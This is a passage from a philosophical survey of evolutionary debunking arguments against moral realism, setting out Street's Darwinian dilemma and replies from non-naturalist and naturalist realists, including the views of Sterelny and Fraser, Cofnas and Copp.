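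Street argued that pain can't help the realist, because its badness depends on the sufferer's reaction to it. Skarsaune replies that she treats four different states as one: disliking a sensation, feeling an urge to stop it, believing there is a reason to stop it, and believing it is bad. An animal can be in pain without having beliefs about reasons. Pain may well require dislike, but leading realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit never said that its badness was independent of dislike. They mean that someone in agony who judges that the agony isn't bad is mistaken. The definition of realism in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* (Shafer-Landau 2012) seems to allow this too. It rules out only the view that moral beliefs are true because they are the object of somebody's attitudes or follow from them. A person with toothache dislikes the toothache, and it would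 be bad for her even if she had no opinion about whether it was.

This is a good answer to Street's argument about pain, but the harmony it describes mostly concerns what is good for oneself. It doesn't explain how anyone came to know that slavery is wrong, since many slaveholders enjoyed owning slaves. Skarsaune allows that other evolved tendencies may mislead us, but he thinks they are weaker. Some people do reject them. Christians teach that harm should be repaid with kindness, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and many deny that outsiders matter less, whereas hardly anyone can stop believing that it is bad to starve. But preachers still have to argue against retaliation after two thousand years, so the tendency to retaliate is not very weak.

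### The moral lottery

Enoch and Wielenberg each start from a moral claim, so a critic can accuse them of assuming what they need to prove. Skarsaune argues by cases, but an astrologer could argue in a similar way. If the stars control human affairs, perhaps they also led astrologers to the truth about the stars. If they don't, most astrological beliefs are false anyway. A sceptic could accept both statements and still have no reason to believe in astrology. Likewise, Skarsaune shows that a realist's beliefs about pleasure and evolution fit together, but he gives no independent reason to believe that pleasure is good.

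Street presses this charge by comparing realism to a lottery, in a passage the philosopher Richard Chappell quotes on his blog, Philosophy, et cetera. Countless value systems contain no contradictions. An ideally consistent Caligula who loves torture could hold one, and someone devoted to counting blades of grass could hold another. Realists think that one such system is true and that causes outside their control happened to give them that system, or something close to it. When asked why they think so, they can only repeat that their values are the true ones. In Street's view, they are like someone who buys a lottery ticket and insists that she has won before hearing the result.

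Chappell replies that the odds aren't comparable. Every ticket in a lottery has the same chance of winning, so a ticket holder should expect to lose. But no random draw settled which moral claims are true, so nobody has to treat "pain is good" and "pain is bad" as equally likely. Suppose there are 1,000 consistent value systems, and only ten condemn needless pain. If all the systems are equally likely to be true, the chance that the true one is among those ten is 1 per cent. Someone who finds it obvious that needless pain is bad could instead put the chance at 99 per cent without contradicting logic or evolutionary theory.

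Chappell also thinks Street conflates being lucky in the mind one has with being lucky in how one uses it. A student who passes a test by guessing every answer doesn't know the answers. Someone who narrowly escaped being brought up in a cult is lucky too, but she can now reason well, and her conclusions aren't guesses. Chappell thinks realists should admit that they were lucky to acquire sound moral judgement, but that this luck gives them no reason to stop trusting it.

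He also doesn't think realists have to defend their moral beliefs without using any of them. He quotes Parfit's comparison with a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about what time it is. Nobody could provide that proof, but this isn't evidence that the clock is wrong.

But creatures who prized torture could also say that they find their values obvious and were lucky to acquire sound judgement. Chappell accepts this. He says that a correct view and a mistaken one can have the same form, and that the torturers' view is wrong in its content. When a commenter asked what discovery about the origin of his moral beliefs would make him distrust them, he answered that there is no neutral test, though he would distrust them if he learned that an all-knowing demon had designed them to be false.

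His reply therefore allows realists to keep their beliefs without contradiction, which is enough if Street's charge is that they can't. But it gives someone undecided between realism and Street's view no reason to choose realism. It also may not help if evolution has already given us a reason to doubt every moral belief. In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk assumes for the sake of argument that it has, and concludes that a proposal by another philosopher, Moon, for dealing with such doubts doesn't work for morality. Realists would be safer denying that evolution casts such a general doubt.

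### Could people have reasoned their way to moral truth?

One way to deny it is to say that people worked out some moral truths for themselves. FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, begins by pointing out that we explain a headache by looking for its cause, but we explain a mathematician's belief that there are infinitely many prime numbers by asking for her reasons. If she gives Euclid's proof, a full explanation of her belief would include the fact that the proof is sound and that she understood it.

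FitzPatrick thinks moral beliefs may be similar. In 2012 the Taliban tried to murder Malala Yousafzai, a schoolgirl who had campaigned for girls' education. People who think this was wrong will cite its cruelty and injustice as reasons. If these are good reasons, people may believe the attack was wrong because they have recognised that the reasons are good. FitzPatrick accepts that this explanation is less economical than one without moral truths, but he thinks it could still be correct.

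FitzPatrick suggests that people have learned to recognise moral truths through long traditions of argument and criticism, just as they have trained themselves to do quantum physics. Street argued against such replies that reasoning about values has to start from values, which selection has already distorted. FitzPatrick points out that selection would have favoured some accurate thinking about good and bad. Our ancestors had to recognise a good place to live, a bad hunting partner, and that they ought not to eat the little brown mushrooms. People could later have extended this ability to questions about how to live.

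The judgement about mushrooms is accurate given the aim of staying alive, and people who got it wrong died. Nothing comparable tested whether that aim was worth having. A person can be excellent at working out how to get what she wants without knowing whether it is worth wanting. FitzPatrick claims only that biology leaves open whether people can discover moral truths, so anyone who says that all moral beliefs come entirely from causes unconnected to moral truth needs a philosophical argument as well as a scientific one. That seems right, but Street does argue philosophically that explanations without independent moral truths are better, and the mere possibility of moral insight doesn't answer her argument. *Can rational reflection save moral knowledge from debunking* (2023) also defends debunking against the appeal to reflection.

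The utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use reflection more boldly. They defend the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that, from an impartial point of view, one person's good matters no more than another's. Selection can easily explain why people favour themselves and their families. Impartial benevolence is harder to explain this way, because someone who cared for strangers as much as for her own children would probably leave fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people came to accept the principle through reason. They therefore trust it, while using evolution to cast doubt on egoism and on special duties to family and friends.

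FitzPatrick says they are "playing with fire", because a critic can invent an evolutionary story about benevolence too. Our ancestors lived in small groups and rarely met strangers, so sympathy for everyone might have served them well enough. Impartial benevolence could be that sympathy applied more consistently in a much larger world. Hooker (2016) also rejects their attempt to debunk egoism and parts of common-sense morality in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*.

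Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives an objection that doesn't depend on any such story. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own garden. A critic tells him there is nothing special about his garden, so he ought to count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. In the same way, if evolution discredits our concern for relatives and friends, it also discredits the wider concern we reach by extending it. Benevolence also needs some account of what is good for people, and the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad are among the easiest to explain by evolution. So if the debunking works at all, utilitarians should worry about it as much as anyone.

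### From blind selection to unreliable minds

Kahane also says that any debunking argument needs two premises. The causal premise is that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't lead people towards the truth, as when someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin.

The causal premise is demanding, because an off-track cause undermines a belief only if it leaves no room for good reasons to have played a part. One medical theory is that a painful skin disease led to Karl Marx's ideas about alienation. Even if the disease first drew him to the subject, he may later have found good reasons for what he wrote. Kahane doubts that anyone has shown evolution to be an undermining cause of all our evaluative beliefs, which vary too much within and between cultures for evolution to explain them all directly.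 If evolution influenced some beliefs more than others, we should lose more confidence in those. Kahane still expects us to lose a lot of confidence, including in some of our most basic beliefs.

Kahane adds that debunking arguments work only against people who think that values are independent of our attitudes. If values depend on our attitudes, there is no independent truth for our evolved beliefs to miss. This suits Street, but it has an odd result for other debunkers. A realist and an antirealist could share a moral belief and learn the same facts about its origin, yet only the realist would have to give it up.

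Hofmann (2018), in *Evolution and Ethics*, finds a gap between the two premises. Whether a belief is justified depends on the mental process that produced it, such as seeing, remembering or guessing. Natural selection influenced what kinds of minds we have by acting on our ancestors over many generations, but it isn't itself a mental process. Even if selection doesn't favour beliefs for being true, the minds it produced may be reliable. For example, selection favoured eyes because they were useful, and they were useful because they were mostly accurate. To close the gap, a debunker would have to claim that whatever selection favours for its usefulness is unreliable, which is false.

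Street would agree about eyes, but she asks how accurate moral beliefs could have been useful. Hofmann answers that they help people gain praise and avoid blame. Suppose that members of a group can usually tell what morality requires, and reward those who do it and punish those who don't. Then people benefit from being good at telling what morality requires. If Kim ought to help an injured neighbour and does so, the others will think well of her and treat her better.

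But in this story, the advantage comes from knowing what the neighbours will reward and punish. If they punished anyone who ate with the left hand, it would help to know that, whether or not there was anything wrong with it. In a slaveholding society, it could help to think that runaways should go back to their owners. On this account, selection favours knowledge of morality only if most people already have it. Hofmann acknowledges that his explanation depends on people having reliable access to moral facts, and he doesn't say how they get it. He concludes that evolution raises no problem for realists beyond the old one of how anybody could know such facts. That may be true, but the old problem is serious, and evolution removes what might have been the easiest solution, that we evolved to detect moral facts.

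### Does the argument prove too much?

If the dilemma also threatened beliefs that nobody would give up, we would have good reason to think it was flawed. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, compares two rules a debunker might rely on. Under the strict rule, we should abandon a belief unless we have good independent reason to think it is true. This would leave us with almost no beliefs. For example, we can't show that our senses are reliable without using them, so we would have to abandon the biology on which the argument rests. Under the milder rule, we should abandon a belief if we have good independent reason to think it is mistaken.

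Under the milder rule, the debunker has to produce evidence of error. Suppose she says that selection led people to care for their own children whether or not that was right. This is evidence of error only if what is right differs from what selection favoured, and to know that, she needs some idea of what is right. If we set aside every moral belief, we can't tell whether the two differ, because for all we would know, morality might consist in leaving as many descendants as possible. But if we keep some moral beliefs, we can use them to correct the others. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova develops this into a dilemma for the debunker: either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we do but can correct them ourselves.

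A debunker might answer that we can distrust a stopped clock without knowing the time. But we can do so only because we know that time passes while the hands stay still. Most realists think that basic moral truths never change, and if it were always noon, a clock that had stopped at noon would always be right. To call our moral beliefs unreliable, the debunker therefore has to show that they probably settled on the wrong values. How probable that is depends on how likely each moval view was to be true to begin with, which Street and Chappell disagree about in the lottery case.

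The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane makes a similar point by comparing morality with mathematics. Debunkers such as Joyce think that evolution gives us no reason to distrust arithmetic, because believing that one and one make two was useful only because it was true. If one lion had gone behind each of two bushes, an ancestor who thought that one and one make nothing might have walked over and been killed. But Clarke-Doane points out that the danger came from the lions, and we can explain it by saying that there was a lion behind one bush and a different lion behind the other, without supposing that numbers exist. If the dilemma undermines realism about morality, it may therefore undermine realism about mathematics too.

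Most realists think that basic moral truths, like mathematical truths, couldn't have been different. If so, it makes little sense to ask what our ancestors would have believed if cruelty had been right, but we can still ask how easily they could have come to believe something else. Suppose selection made it almost inevitable that parents would think they should care for their children. If that belief is true, it was hardly an accident that they got it right. On this view, a strong evolutionary explanation can help the realist, though it helps less with beliefs that could easily have gone another way. Darwin thought, for example, that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

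*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a course handout by the philosopher Selim Berker, applies the dilemma to reasons for belief. A suspect's fingerprints on a gun, for example, give a detective a reason to believe that the suspect held it. Selection presumably shaped our sense of what counts as evidence, just as it shaped our sense of what is valuable. So if the dilemma rules out independent truths about what we should do, it seems to rule out independent truths about what we should believe as well.

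Street accepts this conclusion. She thinks that treating evidence as a reason is part of having a belief. She imagines a man called Ben who agrees that the lack of water makes intelligent life on the Moon unlikely, but who thinks that only amusing considerations are reasons for belief. When Ben says there is intelligent life on the Moon, Street thinks he doesn't really believe it, because he isn't trying to get at the truth. Nobody could have beliefs and be completely wrong about what counts as a reason for them, so she concludes that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes.

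The handout identifies a mistake here. Perhaps Ben has no genuine beliefs about the Moon, but he could still have a genuine, false belief about reasons. For instance, he might respond normally to evidence about what counts as a reason, but a clever, bad argument might have convinced him that only amusement does. So Street hasn't shown that it is impossible to be wrong about what counts as a reason. She can keep her general position by applying the original dilemma to reasons for belief instead, but then she has to say that what we have reason to believe, including about evolution, depends in the end on what we value. Many people who are happy to say this about ethics would refuse to say it about evidence.

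Dogramaci (2022) rejects the contrast between morality and perception. He argues that, as far as philosophy can tell us, evolution is as likely to explain why our moral beliefs are reliable as why our perceptions are. Part of his argument is about what gives thoughts their meaning. On some theories, a thought is about fire partly because fires usually prompt it, so thoughts about fire couldn't be wrong most of the time. If something similar gives moral thoughts their meaning, they couldn't be mostly wrong either.

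But then the lion-like creatures might not be mostly wrong about what they call "right". They and we could each know many truths about different things, and still not know whose to live by. A recent exchange raises a related problem. In *Good as Usual* (2025), the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the view that many claims about what we ought to do are true independently of our minds, and that we know many of these truths. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, objects that even if Williamson is right, knowing these facts doesn't settle what to do, because someone could know everything she ought to do and still ask whether to do it. If that question remains open, answering the evolutionary argument could achieve less than realists hoped.

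### Rebuilding the dilemma from culture

The third-factor replies rely on selection having pushed all our ancestors in much the same direction. Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, removes this advantage by basing the dilemma mainly on culture and psychology, much as Hopster had advised opponents of realism to use history. The argument is aimed only at non-naturalists:

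1. Contingent influences have done a great deal to shape our moral attitudes. An influence is contingent if it doesn't reliably connect those attitudes with the moral facts that non-naturalists believe in.
2. Either these influences are related to those facts or they aren't.
3. If they aren't, our attitudes are extremely likely to be off track.
4. If they are, the influences must tend to give us moral knowledge, but a good explanation of moral progress is unlikely to include this.

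Leffler concludes that, either way, we don't know the moral facts that non-naturalists believe in. Since non-naturalists nearly always say we know some of them, he thinks we should reject their view.

Leffler agrees with Huemer that moral attitudes have changed too quickly in recent centuries for natural selection to explain the change. Evolution may have given people a general disposition to cooperate, but that does little to explain their views on social democracy or the ethics of AI. People also pick up opinions from their own group, avoid those of rival groups, follow prejudices, and reason from values they already have.

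Enoch's reply no longer works against this version of the argument. Every human shares an evolutionary history in which survival mattered, so the value of survival could explain a general match between moral beliefs and the truth. Cultural change has no common direction, and Leffler thinks almost any moral view could become fashionable. He also thinks no single good could connect all of these views with the truth.

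To defend the fourth step, Leffler compares two kinds of explanation of moral progress. Huemer's is that unusually rational people grasp moral truths by intuition and then pass them on. A social scientist might instead suggest that trade between countries makes people think better of foreigners, which makes war less likely. Leffler doesn't claim that this second explanation is correct, but researchers could check its predictions. Huemer's explanation gives no way to predict when or where anyone will have a correct intuition, and an expert who has grasped a truth may look and feel exactly like one who has embraced a falsehood.

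This is a strong objection to explaining history by moral intuition, but the argument's first step assumes more than it may seem to. Leffler counts much of our reasoning as contingent because people can reason consistently from bad values, as an egoist does. FitzPatrick could reply that this proves only that reasoning sometimes fails. He and the debunkers disagree about whether careful moral reasoning is reliable, and a definition can't settle that.

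Skarsaune's reply also holds up better than Enoch's. A culture that teaches someone to enjoy opera leads her to value going to the opera and, if pleasure is good, also makes going good for her. It doesn't matter whether her tastes came from her genes or her upbringing. As before, though, the reply mainly covers what is good for her.

It is also doubtful that almost any moral view could become fashionable. Curry and his colleagues found hardly any society that condemned helping relatives or returning favours. This doesn't help realists much, because natural selection is a likely reason why culture has changed some values so little, and Street's original argument applies to those values. Realists can point to the influence of culture to answer Street's version of the dilemma, or to what all cultures share to answer Leffler's, but either reply leaves them with the other version to answer.

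Leffler's conclusion is narrower than Street's, because he assumes there has been moral progress and that people know some moral truths. He leaves room for constructivists, and for expressivists who think moral judgements express attitudes but can still be true. He also leaves room for most moral naturalists, because the kind of moral facts they believe in could have helped cause that progress.

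## Could evolution have tracked moral facts that are natural facts?

Moral naturalists believe in moral facts that can have effects. This protects most of them from Leffler's argument and also helps them answer Street. If wrongness is a natural condition, it may cause harm, and creatures that could detect it might have outlived those that couldn't.

Street accepts that this gives naturalists a better start, but she asks them to name the natural facts. For example, they would have to say which natural fact is the fact that parents should care for their children, and what our ancestors gained by perceiving it.

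### Truths about living together

In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) think moral truths are truths about human cooperation and the practices that support it. On their view, a moral rule is true if it belongs to a near-optimal package of norms. Such a package would, if people adopted it, produce large gains from cooperation and share them fairly enough for the cooperation to last. The best package depends on a group's size, mix of people and way of life, so a rule could be true for a band of foragers and false for a city.

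On this view, nobody's opinion makes a rule true. Suppose the richest farmers in a village take most of the irrigation water, and everyone considers this just. If this custom gradually leads the poorer farmers to stop repairing the ditches, it is bad for cooperation, whatever the villagers think.

Sterelny and Fraser give two reasons why selection would have made people sensitive to such facts. First, people need others to choose them as partners if they are to benefit from cooperation, and the most reliable way to get a good reputation is usually to deserve it. Second, social life became too complicated for people to settle every question about property, work and family as it arose. They came to rely on standing expectations and to resent anyone who broke them, so people benefited from learning and internalising those expectations.

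People could then arrive at true rules by three routes. The first is emotion. A child who shares her food sees that others are pleased, feels some of their pleasure herself, and learns to value generosity. Because selection has long shaped these emotions for cooperation, what people find repellent is often what a good rule would forbid. Second, people in mixed societies can compare the lives of neighbours who hold different values. They can see which neighbours get help from friends when in trouble, and which are exploited by freeloaders or ruined by feuds. Third, groups compete, and communities whose norms keep the peace tend to do better than others.

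If this is right, people would have held different moral beliefs had cooperation required different things. Sterelny and Fraser give the example of cruelty, which they think rulers stopped offering as public entertainment partly because people accepted a rule against it, and people accepted the rule because it was true. They conjecture that humans would have felt differently about cruelty if cooperation had been possible only by supporting cruel punishments. But the link between moral beliefs and what cooperation requires must be loose, since Roman crowds watched gladiators die for more than six centuries in a society that cooperated on an enormous scale.

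The claim is only that moral thinking partly tracks the truth, as ancient astronomy did. The astronomers of AD 200 thought the Sun was a planet and the Earth was not, but people still used the stars to navigate and to tell the seasons. If the relation between day length and season had been different, they would have noticed. Beliefs about witches did not track the truth in this way. Burning people for bargaining with the devil did not improve the harvest, and burning them for having tainted blood would not have improved it either.

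A belief can also be useful without giving much understanding. In some Amazonian communities, pregnant women avoid predatory fish, which contain more toxins. The taboo protects them, but it wouldn't help them recognise the same toxin in another food. Sterelny and Fraser think people can use knowledge of good norms more flexibly, such as to choose a business partner, run a club or mend a family quarrel.

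Moral opinions also have functions that don't depend on whether they are true. They show which group a person belongs to, and they help people predict each other. Where custom forbids men and women to talk, anyone who ignores the ban causes confusion and attracts suspicion, even if the ban prevents much useful cooperation. Powerful people also shape moral opinion to suit themselves. Sterelny and Fraser therefore suggest that moral thinking may have been more accurate among small bands of roughly equal foragers than in the first states.

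Defenders of the tracking account couldn't say when to expect moral judgement to go wrong. The cooperation view fills this gap by predicting that errors will be most common where people can't choose their partners, can't see how other norms work out, or have to please a ruler.

### Are these facts moral?

In *Morality and evolution 2* (2014), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, the philosopher John Wilkins responds to a draft of the paper. He agrees that selection can track facts about cooperation, but he denies that they are moral facts. He imagines one society in which people look out only for themselves and another that values cooperation. The cooperative society will be better at science, engineering and trade, so its members will live better on average. Wilkins considers this a fact about which means serve a certain end. He argues that it justifies a moral rule only if the end is good,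 and that survival is not by definition good, since perhaps it is better to die with dignity than to live without it.

Part of this objection assumes that a fact about means can't also be a moral fact, which is the point in dispute. People knew about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and the discovery didn't show that they had been thinking of something else. Likewise, a person who thinks murder is simply wrong might be thinking, without realising it, about a rule that cooperation requires. Sterelny and Fraser also say that true moral beliefs help people to get what they want, not just to survive, and what people want may not be to leave more descendants.

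But the comparison with water shows only that such an identity is possible. Whether it holds depends partly on cases in which a norm promotes cooperation but doesn't seem right. Suppose a society could control its bullies only if people enjoyed watching them suffer. Sterelny and Fraser consider a norm of this kind and allow that it might belong to an optimal package of norms. Many people would say instead that the norm was effective but morally bad.

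People with nothing to offer are a harder case. Someone may be too ill ever to help others, and have no friends or relatives who would stop helping if she were neglected. Cooperation could be profitable and stable without her, so a rule that protects her might not belong to any near-optimal package. Sterelny and Fraser could reply that ordinary morality is partly mistaken, as ancient astronomy was. But astronomers gave up the old picture of the heavens because of what they observed, whereas the only reason here to give up the belief that we should care for her is the theory itself.

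Wilkins is also right that people usually treat "murder is wrong" as more than advice. They think a thief shouldn't steal even if he is certain to get away with it. Sterelny and Fraser call morality a version of prudence, because following it is in most people's interest most of the time. They add that evolution made our commitment to morality "ballistic", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Like a thrown ball, the commitment keeps going without a fresh decision at every point, so honest people stay honest even when cheating would benefit them. This explains why most of us feel bound by morality, but it gives a thief who doesn't feel bound no reason not to steal. Sterelny and Fraser acknowledge that they have neither explained moral authority nor explained it away.

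### True and useful at once

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga defends tracking theories without saying which facts people track. Street had argued that her account, on which moral judgements spread because of the behaviour they caused, is simpler and clearer than a tracking theory and explains our values better. Artiga answers each of these three claims.

The dilemma begins by supposing that moral realism is true. Artiga thinks it is then unfair to count moral truths as an extra assumption of the tracking account, since both explanations are being compared on the supposition that those truths exist. He also thinks the complaint adds nothing to the older one that realists believe in more things than they need to. Someone who rejects angels as superfluous doesn't gain a second argument by adding that beliefs about angels would have to track angels.

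The first of these replies is not enough, because even in a house that certainly had a ghost, the wind alone would explain a slammed door more simply than the wind and the ghost together. Artiga gives naturalists a better reply. If moral facts are social facts that everyone already accepts, the tracking account posits no additional facts.

On clarity, he says the real question is whether moral facts can have effects. Naturalists have long argued that they can, and so have some non-naturalists. Shafer-Landau, for example, thinks moral facts inherit their effects from the natural facts that constitute them. Street would have to show that all these proposals fail.

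Artiga's answer to the third point uses the example of crickets. A cricket has two short appendages at its rear, covered in fine hairs that respond to moving air. When the air moves as it usually does before an attack, neurons fire and the cricket runs in the opposite direction. Detecting predators would have been useless to a cricket that couldn't run, and running would have wasted energy if it were unconnected to predators. To explain why the system evolved, a biologist has to mention both the accurate signal and the useful response. Artiga concludes that "it was true" and "it led to useful behaviour" are complementary explanations of a belief, and that no one should expect truth to explain anything without behaviour.

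He adds that a tracking relation could result even if truth played no part in the selection. The philosopher Fred Dretske described how this might happen. A nerve signal happens to occur when predators are near, and by chance it becomes connected to the muscles for running. Selection preserves the connection, so the signal acquires the function of indicating predators.

These are good reasons to reject a forced choice between truth and usefulness, but Artiga doesn't argue that moral judgements do track the truth. His example suggests what they would track if they did. Predators belong in the explanation because running is useful only when there is one. For "she helped me, so I should help her" to be useful, she must have helped, and returning help must generally be advantageous. No moral fact has to be true as well, unless the rightness of returning a favour consists in facts of that kind.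 So although Artiga offers his defence to realists of every sort, it helps naturalists much more.

### Truth from competition between groups

Faria and Campos (2021), in *Social Evolution as Moral Truth Tracking in Natural Law*, give culture the main role. The natural law tradition, which they trace to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, holds that people can discover objective moral rules by using reason to study nature. Earlier Darwinian versions based these rules on desires that all humans share. Faria and Campos object that evolution keeps changing human nature, so they let the content of natural law vary between communities. They read Aquinas as allowing this. For example, if people ought to be free to travel, a country needs a traffic law, but nature doesn't determine which side of the road people should drive on.

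They compare the mind to the immune system, which produces many new antibodies and multiplies those that match an infection. Similarly, people invent new norms, and the norms that solve a community's problems spread. Groups with better norms then outcompete others. For example, the Nuer and the Dinka, two neighbouring African peoples, were genetically similar and lived in the same environment. But the Nuer's marriage customs enabled them to raise larger fighting forces, and they expanded into Dinka territory.

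Faria and Campos hold that morality's function is to help groups survive and reproduce, and conclude that rules which do this are objectively good. This makes it easy to explain how evolution could have tracked moral truth, but only because they identify moral truth with what selection favours. By this standard, the Nuer's marriage customs were morally better than the Dinka's because they helped the Nuer win wars. Faria and Campos accept consequences of this kind, saying that if favouring one's own group is adaptive and treating all groups equally is not, then universal equality can't be the moral truth.

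An obvious objection is that rape and genocide might sometimes be adaptive. They reply that these are usually poor strategies in the long run, because rape breaks the rules that hold a group together, mass rape can leave a conqueror with a divided population, and genocide destroys possible partners. But they admit that acts we find unacceptable may be adaptive in some circumstances, so on their view the case against genocide depends on predicting its disadvantages.

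Most realists would refuse to define moral truth as success. Cofnas argues that, for them, competition between cultures helps no more than competition between genes. If a belief is common because the communities that held it survived, those communities would have survived just as well had the belief been false. These realists need a kind of selection in which somebody's grasp of moral truth determined who did well.

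### Could people have bred themselves to be moral?

Cofnas describes such a process, which he calls "realist social selection", in the same Oxford thesis and argues that it probably never happened. He starts from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how humans acquired a conscience.

Boehm dates the overthrow of dominant males to about 250,000 years ago, when people had become intelligent and communicative enough to stop another bully from taking over. Coalitions of ordinary men then enforced a plan for a society in which men were equal and meat was shared. They punished offenders with anything from teasing to death. People who found the rules easy to accept got into less trouble and left more descendants, and over thousands of generations this produced a conscience.

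The evidence for this account is indirect. Cut marks on animal bones from 400,000 years ago run in all directions, as if several people had cut at the carcass. Marks on bones from 200,000 years ago suggest that one person carved for everybody. This change in butchery is only weak evidence of a change in politics. Among recent nomadic foragers, about half of the recorded executions were of men who had terrorised or dominated their groups.

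Cofnas argues that if the account is right, blind natural selection didn't produce the conscience. Boehm's rule-makers had an idea of a good society and used it to decide whom to punish, unlike the people who gradually turned wolves into dogs by preferring friendlier ones, without having a dog in mind. That idea could have brought moral knowledge into human evolution. If early humans worked out by reason that everyone's freedom and interests deserve respect, and punished those who ignored this, it would be no accident that their descendants inherited moral feelings that matched the truth. Street's dilemma is about natural selection, so it wouldn't apply directly.

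Cofnas responds by shifting the debunking argument from the conscience to the motives of the people who made the rules. Low-ranking primates tend to leave fewer offspring, so natural selection made them resent being dominated. Each man in the coalition could see that he was unlikely to become the dominant male or stay dominant for long, so equality was the best he could realistically hope for. Sharing meat insured him against a failed hunt, and rules against theft and lying also protected him.

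Inherited desires would therefore produce the same rules as moral insight. If insight was responsible, it was a remarkable coincidence that it led to the rules these men already wanted. The limits of their equality also fit self-interest better than insight. Foragers differ widely over the position of women and often give outsiders a much lower moral status. Cofnas doesn't think this is a serious problem for realists, because the first people to see a moral truth might have seen only part of it. But if so, it is suspicious that they saw the part that benefited those who made the rules.

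A naturalist can avoid the coincidence. Boehm calls foragers "intuitive applied sociologists" because they understand what their rules achieve. If moral truths are truths about cooperation, people were discovering moral truths when they worked out which rules would let them live together. Such rules would naturally give most of them what they wanted. But the naturalist then has to justify the claim that moral truths are truths about cooperation.

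### How would anyone know which natural facts are the moral ones?

In her main reply to naturalists, Street is willing to suppose that moral facts are natural facts, and that evolution made people good at noticing facts of that kind. She asks what determines which natural facts are the moral ones, and how anyone could find out.

On some naturalist views, our own attitudes determine what is good for us. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person, leaving morality aside, is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If Ann, fully informed, would want herself to want a long life, then a long life is part of her good. If her attitudes changed so that she would no longer want this even when fully informed, a long life would stop being part of her good. Street therefore classes Railton's view as antirealist and does not object to it here.

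Street argues that if a theory identifies goodness with facts about attitudes, it can't also make goodness independent of attitudes, just as facts about water can't be independent of facts about H₂O. This answers the possible objection that Railton's formula is independent of what Ann wants because it would apply to her whatever she wanted.

Naturalists can try to make moral facts independent of our attitudes by "rigidifying", which means tying the word "good" to the attitudes we actually have now. Suppose these attitudes pick out a set of natural facts, N. We can then say that N would still have been good if we had evolved to care about something quite different, because "good" refers to what we actually care about. But creatures whose attitudes pick out another set, M, can tie their word "good" to their own attitudes in the same way. When we say that N is good and they say that M is, neither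 side is mistaken, just as two people on the telephone can both be right when one says "it's raining here" and the other says "it's dry here". Street concludes that this isn't genuine realism either, because the other creatures aren't missing anything.

| View | What makes N the good | What if our attitudes had picked out M? |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes decide | Our attitudes, whatever they are | M would have been good |
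| Rigidified | Our attitudes as they actually are | N would still be "good" in our present sense, and M "good" in the sense we would then have used |
| Genuinely realist | Something independent of all attitudes | N would still have been good, and we would have been wrong |

Genuinely realist naturalists have to explain how we could discover that N is the good. The naturalists Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink think we discover this by moral theorising. On their view, we start with the judgements we are surest of, such as that Hitler was morally depraved, and ask which features of his psychology made him so. We then adjust our answers until they fit our other moral judgements and our scientific knowledge.

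But natural selection influenced all these judgements, so the dilemma returns. If its influence had nothing to do with which natural facts are the moral ones, then for all we know our judgements follow M when they should follow N. The alternative is that selection made us able to tell which natural facts are the moral ones, which Street thinks is even less believable than the original tracking account. Knowing who had cheated could help an ancestor survive, but it is hard to see how knowing which natural property is identical with wrongness would have helped.

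The lion-like creatures might notice which acts promote fair cooperation, just as we do, but think that what matters is the strength of one's own bloodline. Facts about cooperation and facts about bloodlines are both natural facts. Selection could explain why each species follows the ones it does, but not why ours would be the right ones to follow.

David Copp replied to Street in 2008 that evolution could have brought our moral beliefs close to the truth without selecting them for being true, which he calls quasi-tracking. On his society-centred theory, moral truth depends, roughly, on which moral code would best serve a society's needs, and meeting those needs also tends to help people reproduce. Artiga, who recounts the exchange, thinks this reply may not be enough. Street already agreed that our moral beliefs fit what helps people reproduce. She wanted to know why beliefs shaped in that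 way should also match the moral truth, and Copp doesn't seem to explain this.

She also concluded that Copp's view isn't realist in the sense her dilemma targets, in a passage that the user angra mainyu quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum. Copp uses "realist" differently. His *Varieties of Moral Naturalism* (2012) calls moral naturalism a kind of moral realism, and an optimistic one because it treats even morality's authority as a natural feature.

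A naturalist can also give Vavova's answer to the original dilemma and ask what reason we have to think that our judgements follow the wrong natural facts, since we could not tell without some idea of which ones are right. But this defence works equally well for non-naturalists, so it gives naturalism no advantage.

A more distinctively naturalist answer is to find the moral facts without using moral judgements. Chemists discovered what water is by studying the stuff people drank. Sterelny and Fraser do something similar when they ask what moral thinking evolved to respond to. An anthropologist with no moral opinions could check their answer, so selection's influence on our values wouldn't distort it.

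But on this approach, facts about cooperation are the moral facts because they are what human moral thinking responds to. If another species' moral thinking responded to the strength of bloodlines, facts about bloodlines would be moral facts in that species' sense, and neither species could correctly call the other mistaken. This is very close to the rigidified view. Sterelny and Fraser can still call themselves realists, because whether a rule is good for cooperation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But they can't easily say that a lion-like male who kills another's young is wrong by a standard that applies to him as well as to us. A naturalist who doesn't need such a shared standard has a plausible account of how people came to know right from wrong, but one who insists on it still has to answer Street's dilemma.

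## How does constructivism avoid the dilemma, and at what price?

Street answers her own dilemma by arguing that moral truth depends on what people value. If our attitudes determine the moral truths, it is no coincidence that the two match, even though natural selection influenced the attitudes.

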